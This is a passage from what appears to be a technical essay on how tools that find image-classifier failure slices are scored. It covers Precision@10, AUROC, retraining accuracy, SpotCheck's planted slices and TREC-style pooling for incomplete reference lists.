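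More specific output can still be more useful. Kim and colleagues added background words to the class descriptions of a CLIP classifier, which needs no training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.7% with the dataset's own background names, and to 61.7% with the Bias-to-Text keywords that had positive scores. Part of the difference may come from averaging over more descriptions, though keywords with negative scores lowered accuracy to 45.4%.

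A language model can serve as a judge that accepts different wording but rejects loose matches. Zhang and colleagues used one to score failure descriptions for object detectors. The judge receives one description and a numbered list of correct answers, and replies with the number of the matching answer, or −1 if there is none. Its instructions require a match to have the same objects, context, conditions and actions. Under this rule, 74% of the descriptions from their own tool, GH-ESD, matched the list (precision), and the descriptions covered 90% of the list (recall). The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote GH-ESD's descriptions, so the scores may be biased towards its phrasing.

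### Scores that grade sets of images

Most papers avoid the problem of matching phrases by comparing images. Zhang and colleagues give the reason: people can describe the same failure broadly or narrowly, so a returned slice may correspond to half of a true one, or to two of them, and recall then depends on the matching rule. *Precision@10* avoids this by looking only at the ten images that a tool ranks highest in each slice. Let $s_1, \dots, s_l$ be the true slices, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and let $x_{jr}$ be the image ranked $r$-th in the tool's $j$-th slice. Then

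$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_{j} \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[x_{jr} \in s_i].$$

The score counts only the best match for each true slice and doesn't depend on the descriptions, so a tool that finds ten waterbirds on land can score 1.00 even if it labels them "species" or doesn't label them at all.

Eyuboglu and colleagues based their main evaluation on this score. They built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test has a model and at least one labelled slice on which the model does worse. They reported that Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. For some tests they simulated the classifier and placed its remaining errors at random, because a trained classifier might also fail on slices that nobody had labelled.

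In that evaluation, the simplest baseline sorted images by their label and the model's prediction, without clustering or words, and it beat Domino's clustering method on slices caused by correlations. This makes sense because when a classifier relies on a shortcut, the images it gets wrong are largely those where the shortcut misleads it.

Yenamandra and colleagues adopted the score a year later for FACTS. FACTS first trains a new model with very strong regularisation, which limits what the model can learn and pushes it towards the easiest cue. It then clusters each class by that model's outputs and by CLIP embeddings, producing slices that have no names until someone captions them. Because the new model exaggerates the shortcut, the developer's own model may depend on the cue less than the slices suggest.

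A comparison in the FACTS paper shows how much a tool's score depends on the number of slices it may return. Failure Directions, an older tool, returns one slice per class, while each class in the NICO++ task has five true slices. If no image belongs to two of them, ten images can contribute at most 10/10 across all five, so the average can't exceed 0.20. Failure Directions scored 0.19 in all three settings. Nearly all its images came from mismatched contexts, and the low score reflects the limit of one slice per class.

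AUROC can also score sets of images. It then measures how well the tool's output ranks images in a listed group above those outside it, for instance blond men above all other blond faces. Kim and colleagues turn their keywords into descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and let CLIP assign each image to the closest one. Their ranking scores much higher than those of Domino and Failure Directions on both datasets. But the score depends on CLIP's ability to recognise a forest as well as on the tool's ability to come up with the word. A person who typed in "forest" would get the same AUROC. Kim and colleagues also restricted Domino to two slices, whereas FACTS used 36 per class, so Domino may have done worse than it could have.

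### Accuracy after retraining

The last common score measures whether the output helps to fix the model. The evaluator uses the discovered groups to retrain the classifier, typically with the method of Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group, and reports worst-group accuracy. Kim and colleagues raised it from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA. The same method with the datasets' own group labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the annotations may explain their small lead. It is also within the variation between training runs.

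This score hardly penalises false descriptions. When Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 90.0% instead of 90.4%. They explain that a meaningless keyword selects a roughly random set of images, which does no harm in retraining. The score also doesn't require the right attribute. Sagawa and colleagues got most of the benefit of gender labels from lipstick and four other attributes, so a tool that returned "no lipstick" could score well.

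A person may also select from the output before it is scored. For the Waterbirds retraining, Kim and colleagues sorted images into land and water using the names "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch" for land and "ocean", "beach", "surfer", "boat", "dock", "water" and "lake" for water. The list does not include "bamboo" and "seagull", the single words with the highest scores. These choices are sensible, but the resulting accuracy is partly due to whoever made them.

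Retraining is more informative when the groups are harder to guess. On MetaShift with 1% outdoor cats and indoor dogs, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with ordinary training, 51.6% with the groups from Bias-to-Text and 52.6% with the true groups. In a version with ten classes, all three figures were between 63% and 67%, so retraining could show little effect from any tool.

### One output, several verdicts

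Two imaginary tools describe a classifier's failures on the waterbird class. Tool A returns the word "bamboo" and ranks the test images by their similarity to it. Tool B returns the word "species" and a random selection of the misclassified waterbirds. The attribute list contains "land background", and the test set has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water.

For tool A, we assume that half the land backgrounds are bamboo, and that CLIP ranks all the bamboo images above every other image and can't tell broadleaf forest from water. For tool B, we use the error rates of the classifiers trained by Vitry and colleagues, which were 54% for waterbirds on land and about 8% for those on water.

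| Score | Tool A: "bamboo" | Tool B: "species" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name or synonym of "land" | wrong | wrong |
| Reader's judgement | right | wrong |
| Precision@10 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| AUROC for waterbirds on land | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Tool A's ten highest-scoring images all show bamboo, so they all show land. Its AUROC is the average of 1.0 for the bamboo half and 0.5, or chance, for the other half. In practice it would probably be somewhat higher, since broadleaf forest looks more like bamboo than the sea does. Tool B's precision is the share of errors that are on land, $0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08)$, and its AUROC is $0.5 + (0.54 - 0.08)/2$.

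"Bamboo" is wrong, right, perfect or mediocre depending on the score, and only the reader sees a big difference between a tool that has found the shortcut and one that has found nothing. The two image scores give tool B credit for the classifier's own errors, so I would not accept either as evidence that a tool can name a shortcut.

### The comparisons from 2025

Two papers from 2025 compare many of these tools. GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to propose hypotheses about where a classifier fails. A second model, which handles images and text, rates how well each image fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves.

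The other paper, *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down an image's CLIP embedding into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each class, it masks the parts of the images that activate a feature and measures how much the match with the class name weakens. Features that matter little for recognising the class but are unusually strong in its training images count as biases. ConceptScope then retrieves the ten test images in which such a feature is strongest.

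The table gives Precision@10, with the tools ordered by their results in the 95% setting of NICO++. All rows except ConceptScope come from Zhang and colleagues. "ViG" marks variants that also use the image regions behind the classifier's decision.

| Tool | NICO++ (75% / 90% / 95%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptScope | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GH-ESD | 0.64 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
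| ViG-FACTS | 0.60 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACTS | 0.56 / 0.60 / 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| LADDER | 0.32 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Domino | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Failure Directions | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ViG-B2T | not reported | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Bias-to-Text | not reported | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Bias-to-Text has the lowest score in the table on CelebA, even though its answer, "man", is exactly right. FACTS scores 0.90 there without returning any words.

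ConceptScope has the best scores, but it never examines the trained classifier. It finds features that co-occur with a label in the training data, so it would score 1.00 on Waterbirds even if the classifier ignored the background. It can find a bias even when the test set has no images that break the pattern, which tools that rely on errors cannot do. GPT-4o writes a short description of each feature, but the score doesn't depend on these descriptions.

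The GH-ESD results need a similar qualification. Zhang and colleagues told the language model that the birds in Waterbirds had new backgrounds, and for NICO++ they gave it the names of all six contexts. Because the language model was given the answers, the score of 0.64 to 0.69 mostly measures how well the second model matches images to hypotheses. Their own tests in the 95% setting support this: the score ranged only from 0.67 to 0.69 when they switched the language model that writes the hypotheses, but from 0.51 to 0.71 when they switched the model that does the matching.

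LADDER, a tool by Ghosh and colleagues, retrieves sentences and has a language model turn them into hypotheses. It comes last on Waterbirds in this table, but Ghosh and colleagues report that it outperforms Domino and FACTS in their own experiments. Zhang and colleagues copied most of the other tools' figures from the original papers, so the rows describe different classifiers and the ranking depends partly on who ran each tool. A reader would consider LADDER's words good, since it names the ocean, boats and lakes for waterbirds. It also found that the classifier was right on 97.3% of waterbirds in flight and 68.6% of the others, a difference the reference list doesn't cover.

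### What saturated Waterbirds scores can still tell apart

When several tools score 1.00 on Waterbirds, the remaining differences are too small to rank them. Waterbirds has two true slices with ten images each, so in a single run one image is worth 0.05, and the gap between 0.90 and 1.00 is two images. CelebA has one true slice, so the same gap is one image. Published scores for the same tool vary by as much. Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds and 0.90 for FACTS on CelebA, while Choi and Lim report 0.90 for Domino and 1.00 for FACTS.

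A high score also means less on Waterbirds because half of the test images in each class are on the wrong background, so even random slices can score well. If a tool formed 36 random slices per class, the number FACTS uses, its best slice would have an expected Precision@10 of 0.82. Tool B, which needed only the classifier's errors, would score 0.87 on waterbirds. LADDER scores 0.86, which is in the same range, although it describes the shortcut well.

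CelebA leaves more room above chance. Blond men are about 7% of the blond test faces, so 36 random slices would score about 0.27, and ten random errors on blond faces about 0.2. A score of 0.90 there is good evidence that a tool has separated the men from the other faces, but it doesn't show that the tool's slices are useful for repair. In Zhang and colleagues' retraining tests on CelebA, Domino's slices led to a worst-group accuracy of 82.7% and FACTS's slices to 60.0%, although the table gives both tools 0.90. On Waterbirds, retraining with each of the four tools they tested this way gave between 88.9% and 90.4%, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.8 points.

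Waterbirds is still somewhat useful for evaluation. A tool that does clearly worse than the error baseline has a fault that needs fixing before anyone tries it on harder data. Longer rankings also help. Using 642 images per slice instead of ten lowers the error baseline for waterbirds from 0.87 to about 0.67, because the classifier's mistakes run out after roughly 400 images. Yenamandra and colleagues found that the precision of FACTS on Waterbirds stays fairly stable up to that ranking length.

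The words allow finer distinctions than the images if the evaluator replaces "background" with the four scene types that Sagawa and colleagues pasted in: bamboo forest, broadleaf forest, ocean and lake. Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text with five captioning models. It produced "forest", "bamboo" and "beach" with all five, so a reader whose list contained only "background" would give them the same mark. It produced "lake" but not "ocean" with ClipCap, "ocean" but not "lake" with three others, and neither with LLaVA, the slowest of the five at 1.9 seconds per image.

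## How an incomplete list distorts precision, recall and rankings

After deciding which descriptions match the list, an evaluator usually reports precision, the share of a tool's descriptions that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the tool found. Both measures require a complete list of correct answers, but the reference list for Waterbirds has only one entry.

### Precision with a partial list

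Let $T$ be the attributes that the trained model really uses, $L$ the attributes on the reference list, and $G$ the attributes that the generator names. Assume that the evaluator has confirmed the model's reliance on every listed attribute, so that $L$ lies inside $T$. True precision counts every valid finding, while observed precision counts only the listed ones:

$$P_{\text{true}} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}, \qquad P_{\text{obs}} = \frac{|G \cap L|}{|G|} = P_{\text{true}} \times \frac{|G \cap L|}{|G \cap T|}.$$

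The last fraction, $c$, is the share of the tool's valid findings that are on the list. An observed precision of 0.4 can come from a tool that is right 40% of the time, if all its valid findings are on the list, or from a tool that is always right, if only 40% of its findings are on the list.

Suppose a bird classifier uses five shortcuts, but the list of known shortcuts contains only the land background. Three tools all report the land background. The noisy tool also reports four false shortcuts, the thorough tool also reports the four real shortcuts missing from the list, and the terse tool reports nothing else.

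| Tool | Observed precision | True precision | Observed recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Scored against the list, the terse tool ranks first and the other two tie, even though the thorough tool describes the model perfectly and the third is wrong four times out of five. A developer can therefore raise observed precision most by suppressing every finding that isn't on the list. Combining precision and recall into one number doesn't change the ranking, because observed recall is the same for all three tools.

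An evaluator can remove the terse tool's advantage by requiring exactly five descriptions from every tool. No tool can then have a precision above 0.2 on a one-entry list, and the noisy and thorough tools still tie.

Observed precision can rank tools in the wrong order because $c$ differs between them. If $c$ were the same for every tool, the order would be correct. Suppose 90% of one tool's descriptions are valid and 30% of those are listed, so its observed precision is 0.27. A second tool has a true precision of 0.5, but 80% of its valid descriptions are listed, so its observed precision is 0.40. Tools that find what nobody has documented have the lowest $c$, so observed precision understates their true precision the most.

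Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in toxic comments, which give an actual value of $c$. Six of them matched the list and the models seem to use all ten, so observed precision is 0.6 and true precision is close to 1.

### Recall and the choice of what to document

Recall measured on the list goes wrong in a different way. Let $\ell = |L|/|T|$ be the share of the model's shortcuts that are listed, and let $r_L$ and $r_U$ be the tool's chances of finding a listed and an unlisted shortcut. Measured recall is $r_L$ on average, while true recall is

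$$R_{\text{true}} = \ell\, r_L + (1-\ell)\, r_U,$$

so the list overstates recall by $(1-\ell)(r_L - r_U)$. If a model uses five shortcuts, and a tool finds the one on the list with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.2, measured recall is 0.9. True recall is $(0.9 + 4 \times 0.2)/5 = 0.34$.

An incomplete list can also reverse the ranking of two tools. A tool that finds the listed shortcut with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.6 has a true recall of 0.62. This is nearly twice the other tool's true recall, but the tool scores lower on the list.

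The formula also implies that measured recall is a fair estimate only if the list is complete ($\ell = 1$) or the tool finds listed and unlisted shortcuts equally often ($r_L = r_U$). The second condition would hold on average if the list were a random sample of the model's shortcuts, but it almost never is. Researchers list shortcuts that they built into the data or that somebody noticed, and these tend to be strong, visible and easy to name, like a lake behind a bird. Unlisted shortcuts may be weak or hard to put into words, like the shape of the hair in CelebA. Measured recall is therefore probably too high in most published tests.

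An incomplete list can also make measured recall too low. If a list contained only the watermark on ImageNet's carton images, a tool that captions misclassified images would have a measured recall close to zero even if it were good at finding backgrounds.

### How noisy a score from five entries is

A one-entry list gives each tool a hit or a miss. Over $n$ datasets with one entry each, the standard error of a tool's hit rate $h$ is

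$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.22 for five datasets and a true hit rate of 0.5. Such a tool will find at least four of the five shortcuts in about 19% of evaluations. If a second tool has a true hit rate of 0.7, the worse tool will tie with it or beat it about 36% of the time, assuming that their results are independent.

A standard error of 0.05 requires 100 entries. Training the classifier on Waterbirds 100 times doesn't supply them, because each run tests the tool on the same shortcut, the background. Repeated runs show how much the result varies with training, but not how the tool would do on another shortcut.

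Researchers can add entries to the list by planting them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests for Domino. If the tests are independent, the standard error is about 0.014, so the estimate is precise for the planted slices. But planting more entries doesn't remove the bias in the recall formula, and a finding that isn't on the list may still be correct.

### SpotCheck, a test with every slice known

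Plumb and colleagues concluded that a false discovery rate needs a complete list, and built a test that has one. Their framework, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures from a small set of features: a plain or speckled background, and squares, rectangles, circles or text that can differ in size, colour and texture. A ResNet-18 network learns to decide whether a picture contains a square.

A slice is planted by choosing a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background, and giving every training picture with that combination the wrong label. The network then learns the wrong answer for those pictures. The experiment used 100 such models, each with one to three planted slices in a dataset with six to eight varying features.

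They then checked that the list was complete. Accuracy was about 99% outside the planted slices and close to zero inside them, so any other weakness could affect at most about 1% of the remaining pictures. The same check fails on CelebA, where about four in five errors on blond faces are on women, who are outside the listed group.

The tools return sets of images $\hat\Psi_1, \dots, \hat\Psi_K$, and the true slices are $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$. Let BP be the share of a returned set's images that come from a given true slice. The set *belongs to* that slice if BP is at least a threshold $\lambda_p$.

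Next, they pool all the returned sets that belong to a slice and compute the share of the slice that these sets contain together, $\text{BR}(\hat\Psi, \Psi_m)$. The tool has found the slice if this share reaches a second threshold, $\lambda_r$. The discovery rate (DR) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are

$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{BR}(\hat\Psi, \Psi_m) \geq \lambda_r\right], \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_m \text{BP}(\hat\Psi_k, \Psi_m) < \lambda_p\right].$$

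On the synthetic pictures, both thresholds were 0.8. Suppose a model has one slice of 100 zebra pictures, and a tool returns three sets. "Zebras with people" has 40 pictures, 36 of them in the slice, and "zebras without people" has 50, with 45 in the slice. A third set has 20 pictures, ten of them in the slice. The two large sets each have a BP of 0.9 and together cover 81 of the slice's 100 pictures, so the tool has found the slice and its DR is 1. The third set has a BP of 0.5 and matches no slice, so the FDR is one third. Plumb and colleagues allow sets to combine because a person who saw both large sets would conclude that the model fails on zebras.

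An incomplete list distorts the FDR and the DR differently. The FDR takes a maximum over all true slices, so if a slice is missing from the list, every set that describes it counts as false. A perfect tool that returned one set for each of three slices would have an FDR of 0.67 if the evaluator knew of only one slice. The DR becomes an average over only the known slices, which is the measured recall discussed above.

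Plumb and colleagues compared their tool, PlaneSpot, with three others. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image into two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and clusters the result. Spotlight also uses the classifier's representation, Domino uses CLIP's, and Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a separately trained model. Each tool could return up to ten sets of images.

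| Tool | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.04 for the discovery rates and about 0.01 for the false discovery rates (FDR). Barlow's low FDR looks better than it is because Plumb and colleagues excluded every model on which a tool found nothing from that column.

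With the full list, the evaluators could also find out why the tools failed. Often a tool had merged several true slices into one set. If a list includes only one of those slices, the merged set looks like a poor match or a false finding, and an evaluator can't tell a merge from an error.

As the number of slices in a model rose from one to three, all four tools' discovery rates fell and their false discovery rates rose. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly used models with a single planted slice, and so probably made the tools look better than they are. Waterbirds and CelebA have the same weakness as tests, since each has one documented shortcut.

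Known answers also helped with tuning. On 20 separate models, changing one PlaneSpot setting moved its discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95, more than the gap between PlaneSpot and Domino in the table. A developer with a real classifier has no models with known answers to tune on. Tuning on Waterbirds instead would select the settings that are best at finding backgrounds.

Even a complete list is not unique. If a model fails on every picture with a circle or with text, one correct list is "circles" and "text without circles", and another is "text" and "circles without text". Both lists cover the same pictures, but with both thresholds at 1, a tool that returns the second list and is scored against the first gets a discovery rate of zero. Plumb and colleagues avoided this by planting only slices that differ from each other in at least two features, but natural shortcuts may not meet this condition.

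### The same tools on photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection with the objects in each picture annotated. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The planted slices were either broad, such as "zebras", or specific, such as "elephants with people". Again, the training pictures in a slice had wrong labels.

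Only 65 of 90 models learned all the slices planted for them, meaning that recall was at least 20 points lower inside each slice than outside it. Of the 30 models with one planted slice, 26 learned it, but only 19 of the 30 with three learned all of them. Models were also less likely to learn specific slices than broad ones. The researchers dropped the 25 failed models because a tool would otherwise have scored lower for not reporting slices that the models hadn't learned.

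They relaxed both thresholds to 0.5, and the discovery rates still fell:

| Tool | Synthetic pictures | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Spotlight was clearly ahead of Domino on synthetic pictures and far behind it on photographs. Part of the reason is that Domino uses CLIP's representation of images, and CLIP learned from photographs on the web. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own representation instead, its discovery rate on the synthetic pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight. On a third set of models, trained to recognise birds in photographs from the OpenImages collection, the two tools scored about the same, at 0.57 and 0.56.

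The ranking also depended on how many slices each model had. Domino beat PlaneSpot on COCO models with one broad slice, but PlaneSpot was ahead on those with several. An evaluator who uses only datasets with one documented shortcut could therefore choose a different tool from an evaluator whose models have several.

Plumb and colleagues could not compute a false discovery rate for COCO because a network trained on photographs has weaknesses that nobody planted, and a tool that found one would seem to be wrong. They found an example when they inspected a CelebA classifier. On a two-dimensional map of the training images of blond people, they saw the documented group, blond men, and also a group of blond women playing sports, for whom the model's average confidence in the right answer was only about 50%. Scored against the usual list, "women playing sports" would count as a false discovery.

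Making the list complete therefore made the test less realistic. Wrong labels are an odd way for a model to acquire a weakness, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge, and they tried milder methods on 50 synthetic models. Mislabelling half of a slice's pictures produced the weakness in 36 of them, and mislabelling 30% produced it in five. Leaving the slice out of the training data produced it in none. The 0.88 is a sound measurement of how well PlaneSpot finds this kind of slice in this kind of picture, but it is a poor predictor of how well PlaneSpot would do on a classifier that learned its shortcuts from a correlation.

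### Unjudged documents in search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with incomplete answer lists for decades. They use test collections, which consist of documents, search requests called topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. In an early collection of 1,400 documents, people judged every document for every topic, but this became impossible as collections grew.

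The usual substitute for judging every document is pooling, which the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) introduced on a large scale. The organisers merge the top results from many competing systems and have people judge only that pool. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant, just as every unlisted finding counts as wrong. For the collection that TREC built in 1999, assessors judged 86,830 document-topic pairs, about 0.3% of the 26 million possible.

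In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested whether those judgments were still fair to systems built two decades later. They took results from three neural systems, two conventional baselines and 52 of the original entries that had not contributed to the pool, and had assessors judge the 3,842 unjudged documents. Only 158 of these were relevant, compared with more than 4,700 relevant documents already known. The researchers then ranked all 134 entries with the old judgments and again with the extended ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.993, which means that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of entries changed order.

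The scores went down slightly because, for each system, the new relevant documents it had missed outweighed the few it had found. An evaluator who adds confirmed shortcuts to a list should expect the same fall in recall, which doesn't mean the tools have got worse.

This collection was unusually good, however. Its pool combined the top 100 results from each of 71 entries, some of which people had helped to produce, for example by rewriting queries or by judging results and searching again. These manual entries contributed most of the relevant documents that only one participant found. Pools that are small relative to the collection do worse. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found that the known relevant documents in such pools are disproportionately those that contain words from the topic's title. Relevant documents that match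 the title are the easiest to find, much as a forest behind a gull is the easiest shortcut to find.

*Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) describes a COVID-19 collection that organisers built under time pressure. Neural systems later retrieved many unjudged documents from it that turned out to be relevant.

### Scores that ignore what nobody has judged

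A second approach leaves the judgments as they are and changes the score. In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) proposed bpref, which uses only judged documents. For a topic with $R$ known relevant documents,

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked higher than } r|}{R}\right),$$

where $r$ runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved and $n$ over the first $R$ documents in its results that assessors judged not relevant. Suppose a topic has two known relevant documents and a system returns, in order, a relevant document, two unjudged ones, one judged not relevant, and the other relevant one. Bpref is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.75$, and it would be the same without the unjudged documents. Ordinary precision over the five results is 0.4.

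Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random and checking whether the ranking of systems changed. On the 1999 collection, the ranking stayed close to the original ($\tau$ above 0.9) until only about a quarter of the judgments remained. On a noisier collection, it stayed close until about half remained. Rankings by mean average precision, the standard score, changed sooner.

These tests deleted judgments at random, but real gaps aren't random. Buckley and Voorhees warn that bpref assumes relevant and non-relevant documents are equally likely to be in the pool, and that a good system of a new type might break this assumption. Another way to ignore unjudged documents is to delete them from the results and compute an ordinary score on the "condensed" list that remains. This method had worked well with random gaps, but in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics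 to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) found that it was not reliably better than the ordinary scores when the judgments favoured particular systems or the top of the pool.

In *Inferred AP*, Yilmaz and Aslam took a statistical route. They estimate what average precision would be with the full set of judgments, from a random sample of the pool. With 10% of the judgments, the typical error of their estimate was 0.027, while bpref differed from the full score by 0.148. (Bpref was never meant to estimate that score, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

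Few researchers adopted any of these scores. According to *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023), most still count unjudged documents as not relevant, although it has become more common to report the share of top results that have been judged. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) write in *Corpus Subsampling* that counting unjudged documents as not relevant and deleting them both often give a considerably wrong estimate of a new system's quality.

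### Which remedies carry over to failure descriptions

**Ignoring unjudged items** doesn't work with a typical reference list, because the list has no negatives. Assessors record which documents are irrelevant, but nobody records which cues a Waterbirds classifier ignores. Bpref and precision on a condensed list would therefore both be 1.0 for the noisy, thorough and terse tools. The method becomes usable if the evaluator tests some cues and adds those the model ignores as known negatives. If these included two of the noisy tool's four false findings, its condensed precision would be one third, while the thorough tool's would stay at 1.0. The negatives would need to be cues that a tool might plausibly return.

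**Reporting the share of descriptions that can be judged from the list** works here without changes and takes no extra work. The share is 20% for the noisy and thorough tools and 100% for the terse one, so their precision should not be compared.

Bounds also work here for precision. The lower bound counts every unlisted finding as false and the upper bound counts every one as true, so the noisy and thorough tools each get a range of 0.2 to 1.0. That range is wide but correct, whereas a single figure of 0.2 is misleading for one of them. Recall has no useful bounds of this kind, because the evaluator doesn't know how many shortcuts no tool found. Fröbe and colleagues had a related problem with nDCG, a search score that divides a system's result by the best possible one. Judging another document can also change the best possible result, so the true score can fall outside the supposed bounds.

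**Predicting the missing judgments** is much less promising. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to build an unbiased set of judgments automatically from a biased one, which gave more accurate evaluations than bpref and the other approaches compared. But a document's text contains much of the evidence for its relevance, whereas the phrase "birds in flight" contains no evidence about whether a particular classifier does worse on them. A program would have to predict from what is usually true of classifiers, so it would favour the familiar shortcuts again.

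An evaluator who can test individual findings can estimate a tool's true precision by testing a random sample of its unlisted findings.

Pooling can also be used here, with some changes. The evaluator runs several generators on the same classifier, merges their findings, tests each one and adds the valid ones to the list. Five generators with 20 descriptions each produce at most 100 candidates, which is manageable given that the 1999 assessors judged about 1,700 documents per topic. Each candidate takes longer to judge, though, because the evaluator has to test it on new or edited images instead of just reading it.

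The pool also has to be diverse, and current tools may not be. Domino, Bias-to-Text, FACTS and ConceptScope all depend on CLIP, so a pool made from those four would probably miss whatever CLIP represents badly. Adding a tool such as PlaneSpot, which works on the classifier's own representation, and a person who looks through the errors would help more than adding a fifth tool based on CLIP. The person would serve the same purpose as TREC's manual entries.

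TREC's organisers could check whether a pool was fair to new systems by removing the relevant documents that only one participant had found and rescoring that participant. If its score hardly changed, a new system would probably get a fair score too. An evaluator can do the same with generators. If removing the findings that only PlaneSpot contributed makes PlaneSpot's recall fall sharply, the pool is too small to score a tool that didn't contribute to it. The test can't detect failures that every participant missed, so passing it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

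The main difference from search is that judgments about shortcuts may not carry over to a new model. A document that is relevant to a topic stays relevant whichever system retrieves it, so judgments from 1999 could still rank neural systems in 2022. A shortcut is a property of one trained model. If another laboratory trains a new network on Waterbirds, the background will probably still be a shortcut, but the other entries from the pool may not be, so somebody has to test them again. An extended list is reusable only if the evaluator publishes the classifier's weights with it and other people run their generators on that classifier instead of training their own.

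## Testing findings that are not on the list

The evaluator has to judge every unlisted finding, but many do not need an experiment because they reword an item on the list or describe part of what the class means. Only the others need to be tested on the model.

### Sorting before testing

Two of the three sorting questions compare the set $F$ of images that match the finding with the set $A$ of images that have a listed attribute. The evaluator computes two shares:

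$$a = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|F|}, \qquad b = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

1. Does the finding restate a listed attribute? If so, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1, and the finding counts as listed.
2. Is it a finer part of one? If so, $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is clearly smaller. The finding still counts as listed, with a note of how much it covers.
3. Does it belong to the class itself? It does if changing the feature ought to change the label. The finding may be accurate, but it isn't a shortcut.

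If all three answers are no, the finding is a separate cue, and the evaluator has to test it.

The shares have to come from images in which the attribute and the label are unrelated, such as the Waterbirds test set. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so even "webbed feet" would look like part of the water background.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, a paper they revised in 2026, print keyword lists for Waterbirds and CelebA from four tools. One is Bias-to-Text. SpLiCE breaks down images into words and looks for words that are frequent in one class. Lg has a language model propose attributes from captions and scores them with CLIP. The fourth is their own tool, BEE. Here is how some of the words sort:

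| Finding | Class | Tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bamboo" | landbird | SpLiCE, BEE | finer part of the background |
| "seagull" | waterbird | Lg | class itself, since gulls are waterbirds |
| "lifeguard" | waterbird | BEE | finer part of the background or separate cue |
| "flying" | waterbird | SpLiCE, BEE | separate cue |
| "actor" | not blond | Lg, BEE | restates gender |
| "black hair" | not blond | Lg | class itself |
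| "hat" | not blond | BEE | separate cue |
| "sunglasses" | not blond | Lg | separate cue |

Lg returns "actress" for blond faces and "actor" for the others, so the two words differ in gender. How to judge "seagull" depends on the class. Bias-to-Text also returns it for misclassified landbirds, where it most likely reflects the water behind the birds.

"Lifeguard" could be a finer part of the background or a separate cue. If nearly all pictures that match it show water, it counts as part of the background by the shares. The model might still respond to the lifeguard as well as the water, and testing that requires comparing water pictures with and without lifeguards. "Hat" is easier to test because CelebA has an annotation for hats, but a hat also hides hair. A model may do worse on blond people in hats simply because less of their hair is visible.

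Programs can do some of this sorting, but they make mistakes. BEE discards words that the dictionary WordNet lists as kinds of the class, so it could not return "seagull" for a class of birds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) has a language model discard anything that describes the object rather than its surroundings. On CelebA, the language model classified "blonde hair" as surroundings, although it is the label. Applied strictly, the paper's rule would discard "flying", which describes the bird but is irrelevant to its species. A person can sort twenty findings in a few minutes, so there is little reason to use a program.

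### Accuracy on new images that match the description

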